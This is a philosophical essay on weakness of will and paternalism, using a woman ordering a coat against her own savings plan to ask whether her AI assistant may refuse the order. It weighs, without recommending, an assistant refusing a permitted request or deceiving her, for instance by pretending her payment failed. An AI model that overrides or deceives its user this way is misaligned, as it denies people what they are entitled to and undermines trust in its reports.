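Arpaly thinks people can act rationally against their better judgement. She argues that a person's best judgement is just another belief, and that they may have formed it badly by leaving out much of what they know and want. In one of her examples, Emily has always judged that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once in graduate school, she becomes restless and miserable for reasons that would justify leaving, given what she wants from life. She never realises this. One day she quits on impulse, calls herself lazy,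 and feels relieved without knowing why.

An over-strict plan can have the same effect in Maya's life. Suppose she resolved in June to buy no clothes until she had the whole deposit. By January her old coat has fallen apart and she arrives at work shivering. She cares more about her health and her job than about getting the flat a week sooner, but she has never weighed them against the plan, and she still judges that she should buy nothing. At 11.40 pm she orders a coat and calls herself weak. Given what she cares about, ordering the coat is more reasonable than her judgement that she shouldn't.

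Arpaly concludes in *Unprincipled Virtue* that following her best judgement would sometimes make a person "significantly irrational", while acting against it would make her "only trivially so" (quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia*, 2009). Alison McIntyre had argued in 1990 that akratic action is not always irrational, because a person's judgement can fail to reflect reasons she already has.

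Their opponents often take rationality to be a matter of coherence. On that view, a person has gone wrong if she thinks she ought to do one thing but intends to do another, even if what she does is sensible. Arpaly can agree and still deny that it matters much. She cares more about whether people respond well to their reasons, which they can do without deliberating. The two sides could agree on all the facts about Maya's January and still disagree about whether to call her order rational.

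Arpaly's view doesn't give Maya a rule to follow. She can't resolve to ignore her judgement whenever it is mistaken, because she would change the judgement if she noticed the mistake. An outsider might notice the mistake first, but they would have to know a good deal about her life, and Maya would be insisting that the coat was a bad idea.

Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, defends some akratic acts without assuming that the person's overall judgement is mistaken. He imagines someone who values work more at work and family more at home, and who compromises by deciding to leave for the office at nine. One morning at home, this person may think that he as a whole has most reason to leave at nine, but that the part of him now in control has most reason to leave at ten. Sebo argues that acting on the part's judgement can be rational, just as it can be rational for one member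 of a family to pursue her own interests against the family's. He adds that the parts usually have strong reason to keep to their compromise, because each needs the others' cooperation.

If Sebo is right, Maya's Sunday judgement may deserve respect as a compromise among things she cares about, even though it doesn't express a truer self. But a compromise can be a bad one. A plan that allows no clothes at all, however cold it gets, gives the part of her that loves clothes little reason to keep to it.

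### How observers pick out the real person

When people interfere with someone's choice, they often say that she wasn't herself, or that deep down she wanted something else. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad, and that the observers' own values affected these judgements.

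Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three original studies with 803 Americans. In one, participants read twelve short stories about people who had changed, for instance from mistreating ethnic minorities to respecting them, or the reverse. They rated on a nine-point scale how true each person was now being to the deepest part of themselves. Ratings averaged 6.81 for changes for the better, 5.23 for changes for the worse, and 5.74 for neutral changes, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. But when the change was in how someone treated a romantic partner, Lee and Feldman found no reliable difference on a measure that asked participants to choose between the true self and a "surface self".

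Their other experiment used changes that liberals and conservatives see differently, such as an atheist becoming religious or someone who denied global warming starting to support the environment. These are the average ratings of how far the change came from the person's true self:

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
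| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The difference between the two groups was much larger than in the original study, which had only 201 participants.

Neither experiment described a person in conflict with himself. The remaining original study did, but Lee and Feldman did not repeat it. In that study, as described in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), some participants read about a man who wanted to sleep with other men but on reflection thought homosexuality wrong. Others read about a man who felt distaste for homosexual behaviour but on reflection thought it acceptable. Liberals tended to count the man's belief as part of his true self only when it was accepting, and conservatives only when it was disapproving. If people located the true self in reflection, both groups would have counted the belief in both cases.

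Newman and colleagues also tried a case like Huck's on 54 undergraduates. Half read about Jim, who believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to a pull towards discrimination. For the other half, Jim believes in discrimination but sometimes gives in to a pull towards equality. In both versions he wishes he could stop. Participants agreed more that Jim really valued what he was drawn to when it was equality (an average of 4.41, where 1 meant strong agreement and 9 strong disagreement) than when it was discrimination (6.63). Yet their ratings of how far his feelings and his beliefs drew him that way were similar in both versions.

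The same bias affects what people count as weakness of will. In another of the experiments, 139 adults read about a man who makes a decision and then breaks it. In one version, a hired killer decides to quit but kills again for the money. In the other, he decides to go on killing but gives in to the feeling that it is wrong. A second pair of stories replaced the killer with a robber. Agreement that the man showed weakness of will averaged 5.73 out of 9 when he gave in to the bad impulse and 2.74 when he gave in to the good one.

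Newman and colleagues tested whether beliefs about the true self cause such answers by telling 570 people that a character was good or evil at heart. The answers shifted as predicted, but only modestly, so these beliefs are probably not the whole explanation.

The tendency does not seem to come from American optimism either. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. They also found the belief among Americans with a low opinion of humanity.

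Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, applies these findings to Frankfurt's addict. When a woman craves heroin but hates the craving, most people feel that her desire to stay clean reflects her true self. Knobe then reverses the example, so that she feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could take it to fit in with her friends. Now the desire she rejects, to avoid heroin, seems to reflect her true self. If so, people were responding to the badness of heroin in both cases, not to her second-order desires.

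Knobe also describes a student who stays up at night reading about one subject, although she always concludes on reflection that she should study another. Observers have no reason to think either desire is better. He says that most people think her true self is reflected in her desire to read about the first subject, but he gives no figures.

These experiments test how observers assign a true self, so they can't show that Frankfurt or Watson was wrong about which desires are a person's own. But they make it risky to justify interference by appeal to someone's real wishes. A thrifty friend may sincerely believe that Maya is really a saver, while a friend who loves clothes may believe that she is really a woman of taste held back by her budget. Most of the stories concerned moral right and wrong, so the effect may be weaker for buying a coat, though many people regard thrift as a virtue. An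 AI system that learned from human verdicts on such cases might acquire the same bias, but these studies tested only people.

Anyone who claims to side with a person's judgement can test that claim by reversing the example. Suppose Maya has resolved to work past midnight all week and still thinks she should. At 11.40 pm she asks her assistant to close her files and put on a film, saying she knows she will regret it. An assistant that refuses her the coat out of respect for her better judgement ought to refuse her the film as well. If its designers want it to play the film because she needs rest, they are relying on their own view of what is good for her.

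## Does a choice deserve respect simply because it is voluntary?

An assistant that can't tell which of Maya's wishes is really hers could defer to whatever she voluntarily chooses. It would order the coat and play the film, and it wouldn't need a view about thrift or sleep. Many liberal philosophers defend such a rule for choices that mainly affect the chooser. They disagree about why voluntary choices matter, and some of their reasons apply to Maya's akratic choices better than others.

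### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill says that an official, or anyone else, may seize the man and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

The mistaken Maya resembles this man because she doesn't want a coat she can't return. But an assistant has time to warn her, so Mill's argument supports telling her that the sale is final rather than quietly dropping the order.

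Now suppose the man has read a warning sign and walks on. Mill thought that when harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reasons for crossing justify the risk. Others should warn him and then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. Someone who seizes the ignorant man does only what he would do for himself if he knew about the bridge, but anyone who stops the man who has read the sign is overruling him, because he has already had the chance to turn back. The akratic Maya is like the man who has read the sign, since she knows that the coat can't be returned.

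Grill takes Mill's "desires" to mean preferences, which Grill defines as overall evaluations. If liberty is doing what one prefers in that sense, Maya isn't exercising it when she orders the coat, and stopping her wouldn't reduce it. By the same reasoning, confiscating a smoker's cigarettes wouldn't reduce her liberty if she admitted that she ought to quit, and Mill can hardly have wanted that conclusion. Grill thinks Mill was too quick to conclude that stopping even the ignorant man doesn't infringe his liberty, since the man does choose to cross.

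Mill also had practical reasons for leaving people alone, which Grill's encyclopedia entry summarises. One is that each person knows her own interests best and cares most about them. This usually counts against interference, but the akratic Maya has already used that knowledge to conclude that she shouldn't buy the coat. Another is that people develop their characters by making their own choices. This reason gives slightly more support to placing the order, since she may learn to resist such purchases if nobody stops her, although she may instead get into the habit of making them.

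### Feinberg's sliding scale

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's position into a detailed theory. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he asked what the state may make criminal. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that if someone's choice is voluntary enough, the harm it does to her is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. On his view, preventing that harm is always a good reason when the choice is not voluntary enough, though other reasons may outweigh it.

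On this view, according to Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, a choice can be less voluntary because the person is coerced, lacks relevant facts, is in a disturbed emotional state, reasons badly, or doesn't think the matter over. Few decisions are free of all these defects, so Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. The more likely, serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary he requires the choice to be before others must leave it alone. Agreeing while distracted may be voluntary enough for a haircut but not for selling a house.

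If Maya buys the coat, she will certainly lose 300 dollars and can't get them back, but that is a small harm if she has the money. So her choice doesn't have to be especially voluntary. If she has changed her mind, she easily meets the standard. If she is mistaken, she meets it once someone warns her that the sale is final. If she is compelled, her choice is much less voluntary because she has lost control of what she does, and on Feinberg's view others may protect her.

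The akratic Maya is harder to classify. Nobody is coercing her, she has the facts, her reasoning is sound, and she has thought it over. She seems to choose at least as voluntarily as the Maya who changed her mind, and perhaps more so if that Maya changed it in a hurry. Yet Feinberg, whom Begon quotes, says that defective choices count for less because they can be as "alien" to a person as someone else's choices. An order Maya thinks she shouldn't place could seem a little alien to her too. Most of the conditions on the list concern how a person reaches a decision, but in akrasia the failure comes after the decision.

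A defender of Feinberg could add that a fully voluntary choice must match the person's judgement. Staying up too late and having a third beer would then often be less than fully voluntary. This would make little difference for a coat, because the standard of voluntariness is low. But suppose Maya asked her assistant to bet the whole deposit for the flat on a horse, while saying she knew she shouldn't. The standard would then be very high, and whether akrasia makes a choice less voluntary could decide whether anyone may stop her.

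Begon reports that critics object to soft paternalism from both sides. Some think it permits too much, because it allows people to intervene just to find out whether a choice is voluntary. An assistant could take that as permission to question its user about every late-night purchase. Whoever decides how voluntary a choice must be may also build their own mistrust into the standard. Someone who thinks a 300-dollar coat is absurd will find it easy to believe that buying one at midnight isn't voluntary. Arneson adds that some people's settled values include acting on impulse and avoiding careful thought. Other critics think soft paternalism permits too little, because it lets people do themselves any amount of harm once their choice is voluntary enough.

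One proposal for avoiding the threshold is to give people stronger rights over their more autonomous choices. Steven Wall considers this on behalf of libertarians, who would otherwise have trouble allowing even soft paternalism, because stopping the ignorant man at the bridge also limits his control over himself. Begon points out that someone would still have to decide how autonomous a choice must be to get strong protection.

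### Hard in one sense, soft in another

Refusing the akratic Maya's order is hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense, but writers also use "hard" and "soft" in other ways. Begon notes that some call paternalism soft when it helps people reach their own goals, and hard when it serves goals that other people think good for them. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) mentions a third use, based on method, in which soft paternalism makes an option less attractive, for instance by taxing it, and hard paternalism makes it unavailable.

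| What separates soft from hard | Refusing the akratic Maya's order |
|---|---|
| Whether the choice is voluntary enough | Hard |
| Whose goals the interference serves | Soft, because the goal is hers |
| Whether it discourages the act or makes it impossible | Closer to soft, because she can still use the shop's website |

So people can disagree about a refusal depending on whether they object to paternalism for imposing foreign values or for overriding voluntary choices.

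### Grill: respecting more than one thing

Grill argues that a person's choices, her actual preferences and what he calls her true preferences all deserve respect. Each gives other people some reason to help her satisfy it, or at least not to frustrate it. These reasons can conflict, and one that is outweighed still has some weight. He contrasts this view with most theories of respect, which he argues assume that only one thing in a person's will deserves respect, such as her choices or her informed preferences.

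Grill argues that people's actions belong to them even when they act by mistake, in ignorance or against their better judgement. He supports this with the case of a person who knocks over a badly placed vase. She isn't to blame if she couldn't have seen it, but perhaps she should still pick up the pieces and sympathise with the owner. If what we do is part of who we are, Grill argues, then others have a reason to respect what we do.

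To isolate this reason, Grill imagines a diner who has to take one of two hummus wraps. She is indifferent between them and takes the one on the left. If a colleague then swaps it for the other, she is no worse off and the swap frustrates no preference about wraps, but it still seems disrespectful. She may have a preference against interference, but Grill replies that the swap would be somewhat disrespectful even if she didn't mind it.

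Grill then imagines a vegetarian who picks up a beef wrap by mistake. Her colleague has good reason to step in, since the vegetarian will otherwise be disgusted or waste time and money on another lunch. But he thinks it would be a little disrespectful for the colleague to just take the wrap out of her hand and replace it with a hummus one.

The hummus example is convincing, but it shows only that a choice counts when the person has no preference against it. The beef wrap is closer to Maya's case because the vegetarian's choice goes against her preference. However, swapping the wrap may seem disrespectful only because the colleague could have said "that's beef" and let her change it herself. Maya's assistant has nothing comparable to tell her. So the claim that Maya's akratic order deserves respect has to rest mainly on the idea that the order is hers, in the same way that the accident is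 the vase-breaker's.

Grill argues next that preferences matter even without a choice. In his example, a woman who always prefers trendy jackets to windproof ones, even for hiking, arrives for a hike without outdoor clothes. Her friends have one jacket of each kind to lend, and she regards the decision as theirs. Grill assumes that her preference is only a matter of taste and that the windproof jacket would be better for her. He thinks her friends still have some reason to lend her the trendy one. By the same argument, Maya's judgement that she should leave the coat gives the assistant some reason not to order it, even if the coat would do her good.

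When a person's preferences conflict, Grill weighs them by intensity, which he measures by what she would sacrifice to satisfy them. If she would pay 5 dollars to eat her cake and 7 dollars to keep it, her preferences on balance favour keeping it, with an intensity of 2 dollars. Suppose having the coat is worth 40 dollars to Maya beyond its price, and keeping the flat on schedule is worth 60. Her preferences then favour leaving the coat by 20 dollars.

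This method can fail to recognise akrasia. At 11.40 pm on Wednesday, Maya is willing to give up 300 dollars and some progress towards the flat for the coat. If the assistant measured intensity by what she would sacrifice at that moment, it would conclude that she preferred the coat and wasn't acting akratically. To avoid this, Grill would have to measure intensity in another way or at another time. Measuring it on Sunday would favour Sunday's ranking from the start, which needs a separate defence.

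### True preferences

Actual preferences can also rest on false beliefs. Grill imagines a man who crosses the unsafe bridge because he thinks it is the only way to save his family from ruin. He wants to save them more than he wants to live, so his actual preferences favour letting him cross. But nothing he can do will save them, so it seems callous to let him risk his life.

Grill therefore gives extra weight to true preferences. To find them, he starts with the preferences the man already has and removes as few as possible, and the weakest ones, until the world could satisfy all that remain. He doesn't ask what the man would want if he knew everything, since a fully informed version of him might be a very different person. Grill's method removes the preference for saving the family, which nothing can satisfy, and keeps the preference for staying alive, which favours stopping him. In the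 cake example, it removes the weaker preference for eating the cake, and the preference for keeping it stays at its full 7 dollars instead of dropping to 2.

The mistaken Maya's preferences conflict in a similar way. She wants to order this coat and doesn't want to order a coat she can't return, much as Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and didn't want to marry his mother. The akratic Maya has the facts right, so her true preference is the same as her actual one. The four cases look like this:

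| Maya | Is her choice voluntary? | Her choice | Her actual preferences | Her true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Not fully | Order | Mixed | Leave |
| Changed her mind | Yes | Order | Order | Order |
| Compelled | No, or not fully | Order | Leave | Leave |
| Akratic | Apparently yes | Order | Leave | Leave |

Feinberg asks only whether Maya chooses voluntarily, and by that test the akratic Maya belongs with the Maya who changed her mind. If we ask instead what she chooses and what she prefers, she belongs with the compelled Maya. Grill thinks even substantially nonvoluntary choices deserve some respect, and he gives a choice more weight the more central it is to the person's plans or life story. He doesn't say that a choice should also count for more when the person could have done otherwise, which seems a gap, since a compelled order is poor evidence of what Maya has decided.

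Grill discusses a case much like Maya's. A Jehovah's Witness prefers, on religious grounds, not to have a blood transfusion, but under severe stress he consents to one and then loses consciousness. The transfusion isn't urgent, and he will probably wake soon. Grill expects most readers to feel some reason to follow the patient's preference despite his consent, even if he might refuse the transfusion when he wakes and be worse off for it. Buying a coat isn't urgent either, but Maya is awake and can tell the assistant again to place the order if it waits.

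Grill holds that when a person's choice and preferences conflict, nobody can respect them all, so whoever deals with her will fall short of full respect without being at fault. Buying a coat isn't central to Maya's life, which makes her choice easier to outweigh, but her preference against buying it may not be intense either. Grill's account explains why either response would leave something to regret, but it includes no formula a designer could use to choose between them.

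### Which self is hers?

The economist Robert Sugden thinks public policy should respect people's choices and not try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. In a passage quoted by Grill, he finds it "more natural and more sensible", for most people most of the time, to identify with the self who buys, sells and consumes than with the self who makes plans or judges her life as a whole. On this view, we should listen to the Maya who taps "order".

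Grill replies that a person who declares "I am my acting self" is reflecting on her life as a whole, so Sugden relies on the reflective self he wants to set aside. Sugden could concede this and say that, on reflection, people endorse all their choices. Grill asks why they would, since they know many of their choices rest on mistakes.

Grill's question has at least one answer. A person may value being impulsive, as Arneson suggests, and decide that she would rather live with some bad purchases than have anyone check them. If Maya thought this, then on reflection she would want the assistant to follow her orders. But Sugden's argument works only if people hold that view, and what Maya said on Sunday suggests that she doesn't, at least about buying clothes late at night.

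The philosophers Christian Coons and Michael Weber raise the opposite objection, which Grill also quotes. They argue that a person can't genuinely endorse a choice that doesn't reflect her values, and ask why anyone else should respect it. Grill accepts this when he argues against Sugden, but adds that people can identify with a choice as an expression of themselves without endorsing what they chose. On Thursday morning, for example, Maya might say, "It was a stupid thing to buy, but I bought it, and nobody made me."

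That attitude is recognisable, and it would be odd for Maya to treat the purchase as someone else's doing. But accepting responsibility afterwards is different from giving others a reason to help beforehand. A man who sends his brother a furious message may accept that he wrote it, but his friends had no duty to help him find crueller words. Grill has shown that the akratic order is Maya's, but he needs a further argument to show that this gives the assistant more than a weak reason to carry it out.

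### Conly: helping people get where they want to go

Conly denies that respect for people requires leaving them to their bad choices. If a friend were about to drink antifreeze and refused to believe it wasn't a sports drink, she would grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary choices are similar, because people reason badly in predictable ways and so defeat their own goals. Education and incentives help only a little. About 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she wrote, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. She would ban cigarettes and limit how much debt people can run up.

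Conly also rejects Feinberg's division between voluntary and involuntary choices, because she finds no clear point at which one becomes the other. Motorcyclists who ride without helmets know the danger, but they may not vividly imagine life with a brain injury. She says they "sort of know", and that most of us are in this state most of the time. Unlike Gerald Dworkin, who asks which restrictions rational people would agree to, Conly asks only whether the benefits of interfering outweigh the drawbacks, including the psychological ones.

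Feinberg already treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, so a lack of sharp boundaries is less of a problem for him than Conly suggests. There can still be a difference between the man who believes his glass contains a sports drink and the Maya who knows exactly what she is buying. Conly's argument is strongest where people make errors in thinking. It extends to the akratic Maya only because a refusal would also serve a goal she has set herself.

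Even then, her test may favour placing the order. Conly wants to prevent choices that are gravely bad for people, and getting a flat slightly later isn't gravely bad. The assistant would have to weigh the small benefit of interfering against Maya's annoyance and the chance that it has misread her. Conly also gives the power to interfere to an elected government, partly because she thinks it would be chaotic and inefficient for individuals to interfere with one another. She doesn't argue that a company may exercise the same power through its products.

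### Does the order express her rational will?

People's dislike of paternalism also seems to involve more than its costs and benefits. Coons and Weber, in their introduction to *Paternalism: Theory and Practice*, observe that opponents of paternalism don't usually complain that it fails to work, and wouldn't welcome a breakthrough that made it work. Cholbi's explanation, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), is that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist puts her own judgement or agency in place of another person's rational will, and so treats that person as an inferior. David Enoch similarly calls having the last say over one's own affairs "sovereignty".

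Cholbi divides the rational will into three powers. Recognition is the power to see something as worth choosing at all. Discrimination is the power to select among the things one recognises as worth choosing. Satisfaction is the power to carry out what one has selected, which takes self-control. His example is a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult son from drinking, and who could deceive him in three ways:

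- She could hide alcohol from him altogether by eating only at restaurants that don't serve it and changing the channel during advertisements. This interferes with recognition.
- She could exaggerate the dangers of drinking, which interferes with discrimination.
- If he has already decided not to drink, she could conceal that a hard-drinking friend has called to invite him out. This interferes with satisfaction.

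Cholbi considers the first deception the worst and the last the mildest, because the powers that set a person's goals matter more to who she is, and interfering with them shows more mistrust. A mother who conceals the call shares her son's goal and doubts only that he will stick to it. Cholbi adds that other features of an act can affect how wrong it is overall. Tying someone to a chair to keep her from dessert may be worse than lying to her about how it tastes, even though the lie is more objectionable as paternalism.

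By the same ranking, an assistant would wrong Maya most by hiding clothes shops from her search results, less by exaggerating how long the coat would delay the flat, and least by pretending her payment had failed. If it openly refused instead of pretending the payment had failed, it would interfere with the same power without lying.

Whether Maya's order expresses her rational will is less clear. Cholbi takes rational agency to be the ability to choose and act on reasons whose authority one recognises. Maya sees that the coat is worth having, and she orders it for a reason. But when she weighed it against the flat, she selected the flat, and then didn't act on that selection. Insofar as she has exercised her rational will, she has decided against the coat, so an assistant that refuses her order could claim to be carrying out that decision.

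Cholbi gives some reason to resist this claim. He grants that people's rational powers are often unreliable, but he replies to Conly that respecting those powers must include respecting them when they fail. He thinks that as long as someone is minimally competent, others should set aside much of their evidence about how well she reasons, as a judge sets aside hearsay. In his example, the mother wrongs her son a little even though they share a goal, because exercising self-control is up to him. An assistant that refuses Maya also takes over her self-control, even though its goal comes from her. So on Cholbi's view, stopping the order could be mildly wrong even if her rational will doesn't support the order.

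### Van Oosterum's criticism

Van Oosterum, in *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, doubts that anyone can rank paternalistic acts by the rational power they affect. A mother might, for example, hide alcohol from her son. If he becomes an alcoholic, then in fifty years he may be ill, depressed and have little psychological connection with the young man who started drinking. Derek Parfit argued that it can be wrong to do to one's future self what it would be wrong to do to another person. If so, the mother may do nothing wrong, although Cholbi ranks this kind of interference as the worst.

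In van Oosterum's other example, doctors want to give a Jehovah's Witness a transfusion that he refuses and doesn't need in order to survive. They could hypnotise him so that he never thinks about transfusions, which interferes with recognition, or to paralyse him so that he can't get away, which interferes with satisfaction. Van Oosterum finds the paralysis more repellent, though he allows that both may seem equally bad. Cholbi could reply, as he does about the chair, that the paralysis is worse because it is violent, not because it is more paternalistic. But if other features so often decide how wrong an act is, Cholbi's ranking gives little guidance in practice.

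Van Oosterum suggests a repair that uses what philosophers call modifiers, which are facts that strengthen or weaken an existing reason. A half-price offer on coffee strengthens your reason to visit a café if you like coffee, but gives you no reason to go if you dislike it. He proposes that there is always a reason not to interfere with someone's rational will, and that modifiers affect its strength. The reason is stronger if the interference affects recognition or if the person's goal matters a great deal to her, and weaker if her choice will badly harm a future self who is very different from her.

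The last of these hardly applies to Maya, who will be much the same person next year, though her deposit will be slightly smaller. How much the coat matters to her could make more difference. If she wanted it for her father's funeral on Friday, the assistant would need a much stronger reason to refuse, even if she still thought she shouldn't spend the money.

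## Can what a person would have chosen justify overriding what they did choose?

A designer whose assistant refuses to order Maya's coat might say that Maya would have agreed to the refusal if someone had asked her on Sunday. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, which is very persuasive in some situations. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a transfusion. Doctors usually need consent for a transfusion, and this patient can't give it. But she would surely have agreed if she had been awake, which seems to make the transfusion permissible.

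The patient has made no decision about the transfusion, so giving it does not overrule her. But Maya is awake and has decided to order the coat, and the designer wants to replace that decision with one she never made.

People do sometimes override an actual refusal on these grounds. In Enoch's version of Mill's bridge, you hold back a stranger who doesn't speak your language until an interpreter arrives. He objects, but he would agree if he knew the bridge was unsafe. His objection comes from ignorance, which the interpreter will soon correct. Maya is akratic, so she already knows what the interpreter would tell her and is acting against her own judgement.

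"She would have agreed" can be a poor excuse for not asking, even when the person has decided nothing. In *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, Lillehammer imagines students who raid his bookshelf while he is at a conference. The raid isn't legitimate just because he might have lent them the books. He allows that hypothetical consent can justify something when a person is merely forgetful or distracted. Enoch borrows a sharper case from Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Maya's assistant can ask her on Wednesday whether she wants it to refuse. If she says no, the designer has to explain why the answer she would have given on Sunday should count for more than the one she has just given.

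### An insurance policy against weakness

Gerald Dworkin tried to explain this in an essay from the early 1970s. He argued that because people know they are prone to irrationality, ignorance and weak will, it would be prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" by allowing an elected government to restrict them for their own protection. Nobody actually signs such a policy, but in his view a restriction is justified if fully rational individuals would accept it. They would insist on limits, because they would be giving the government almost open-ended power.

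He thought they would want protection from decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, such as taking an addictive drug, and from decisions they make under extreme pressure. He thought they would reject an absolute ban on suicide but accept an enforced waiting period.

Gerald Dworkin's comparison of two drivers who don't wear seat belts shows how akrasia affects the case for paternalism. The first driver knows the injury statistics and insists that the bother of fastening the belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin suspects that this weighing is irrational, given the man's other plans, but forcing him to buckle up would mean correcting his values. The second driver is Dworkin himself, who weighs the risk much as everyone else does, concludes that he ought to wear the belt, and doesn't. He finds the case for paternalism clearly stronger here, because nobody would be imposing a good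 on him that he rejects. He says the same about a smoker who knows the facts and wants to stop but lacks the willpower. Coercion would help the smoker achieve his own goals, and Dworkin sees "no theoretical problem" with it.

This seems too quick, because wanting to stop smoking is different from wanting someone to stop you. He half admits this when he notes that only some smokers wish to be stopped. Maya can think that she shouldn't buy the coat and also think that it is nobody else's business. If someone had asked her on Sunday, she might have said, "It's a terrible idea, and if I ask for it, order it." Her judgement against the coat is evidence that she would have agreed to a refusal, but it doesn't prove that she would have.

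It is also doubtful that rational people would agree to a policy that covered coats. Gerald Dworkin puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. Adapting a saying about criminal trials, he writes that it is better for ten men to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. He also requires the authorities to use any alternative that doesn't restrict liberty, even an expensive or inconvenient one. Losing 300 dollars is neither dangerous nor far-reaching, and the assistant could remind Maya about the flat. More people would agree to a policy against betting the whole deposit on a horse. Even then, Dworkin, like Conly, gives the power to interfere to an elected government and not to a company.

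### Is it consent at all?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who did not share Gerald's view on this point, rejected such arguments when criticising John Rawls. Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would agree to under fair conditions. Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even "a pale form" of one.

Enoch isn't sure this was fair to Rawls, but he thinks the same point is a problem for hypothetical consent. Consent is a power, which I use when I make it permissible for you to drive my car by telling you that you may. If I never tell you, I haven't used the power, and it is hard to see how it helps that I would have used it in other circumstances. Enoch compares this to consoling a thirsty person with the thought that there would have been water if things had gone differently.

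Maya's case looks worse than the car owner's. She never authorised a refusal, and she used her power over her own money when she placed the order.

### The Transitivity Argument

Suppose that hypothetical consent counted for something anyway. We could still ask why the unconscious patient would have consented. Presumably she wants to go on living, is afraid of death, and cares about people and projects that she will lose if she dies. Those already look like good enough reasons to treat her, so the doctor can apparently skip the question of what she would have said. Many philosophers have made this point. Enoch sets it out in steps and calls it the Transitivity Argument:

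1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. The patient would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the underlying reasons.
5. So the patient's hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

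If the argument succeeds, it also undermines the designer's defence of refusing Maya. She would have agreed to the refusal because a flat matters more than a coat. That is then the designer's actual reason for refusing, which makes the refusal ordinary paternalism.

Enoch accepts the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. He draws a parallel with science, where biological facts hold because of chemical facts, and chemical facts because of physical ones, but nobody concludes that chemistry explains nothing. Several physical structures might make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same effect on a cell, then the substance's solubility explains the effect better than a description of its particular structure, because that description includes details that made no difference.

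The patient's reasons might vary in the same way. She could have agreed to the transfusion out of love of life, duty to her family, blind obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases, but not if she would have refused, then what matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason. Similarly, with actual consent, a doctor who has a patient's signature doesn't usually need to know why she signed.

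Enoch also distinguishes the patient's reasons from the doctor's. Suppose the patient's religion forbids transfusions. Her reason to refuse one is the religion's teaching. The doctor's reason to respect her refusal is that she is committed to that teaching, which the doctor may think is nonsense. The doctor would have the same reason if she were committed to another faith with the same rule.

Enoch says this shows only that hypothetical consent could matter, and that much depends on the condition. "If she had been awake" leaves open what the patient's reasons are, but "if she had been rational" may not. This is because we have to work out what a rational person would agree to by asking what there is good reason to agree to, and our own view of those reasons then determines the answer. Gerald Dworkin's appeal to what rational individuals would agree to runs this risk. Enoch grants that the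 risk disappears if being rational means only pursuing one's own ends effectively.

A designer could pick an equally thin condition for Maya and ask what she would have ordered if she had acted on her own judgement. She would not have ordered the coat, whether she was saving for a flat, a motorbike or her sister's wedding. So Enoch's reply works here, and the designer can refuse the order without deciding whether a flat is worth saving for. But the hypothetical wasn't needed to find this out, because Maya told the assistant on Wednesday night what she thinks of the purchase. The designer still has to show that her judgement should override her request.

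### The Christian Scientist and the man who fears needles

To find out when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch compares five patients, all of whom need a transfusion to live. One is the ordinary unconscious patient. Two are Christian Scientists whose faith, as he describes it, forbids transfusions, and two are terrified of needles. He gives his verdicts as intuitions and says where he is unsure:

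| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | May the doctor give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unconscious | Would agree if awake | Yes, and perhaps must |
| Afraid of needles, unconscious | Would refuse if awake | Yes, and perhaps must |
| Christian Scientist, unconscious | Would refuse if awake | Unsure, but it is more troubling than treating the unconscious man who fears needles |
| Afraid of needles, conscious | Refuses | Unsure |
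| Christian Scientist, conscious | Refuses | Unsure, but it is more troubling than treating the conscious man who fears needles |

Enoch would treat an unconscious man who fears needles, even though the man would have refused if he had been awake. So a doctor can't decide whether to treat a patient just by considering what the patient would have said.

Asking what the two patients would have said if they had been rational doesn't help either. Even if reason would rid the Christian Scientist of her faith and the other patient of his fear, so that both would consent, the cases still seem different. Asking how they would feel afterwards doesn't help, because the Christian Scientist might be perfectly happy to have survived if her religion forbids accepting blood but doesn't hold that it is bad to have received it.

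Enoch explains the difference by saying that the Christian Scientist's refusal comes from something deep in her, while the anxious man's does not. She wants to have her faith and wants it to guide her. He would be glad to lose his fear, and may think of it as something to overcome. Enoch uses Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires to make this more precise, but he doesn't need Frankfurt's answer to the regress, because he relies only on the fact that her desires support one another and the anxious man's don't. Giving her blood is an "assault on the self", while giving it to him frustrates a desire he doesn't stand behind. Enoch says the doctor's main problem goes away if the man faints but remains if the Christian Scientist does.

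So the hypothetical consent that matters is what people would agree to under conditions that bring out their deep commitments and filter out the desires they are alienated from. Enoch admits that someone might find a better explanation of the five cases, but his does seem to capture why the two refusals feel so different.

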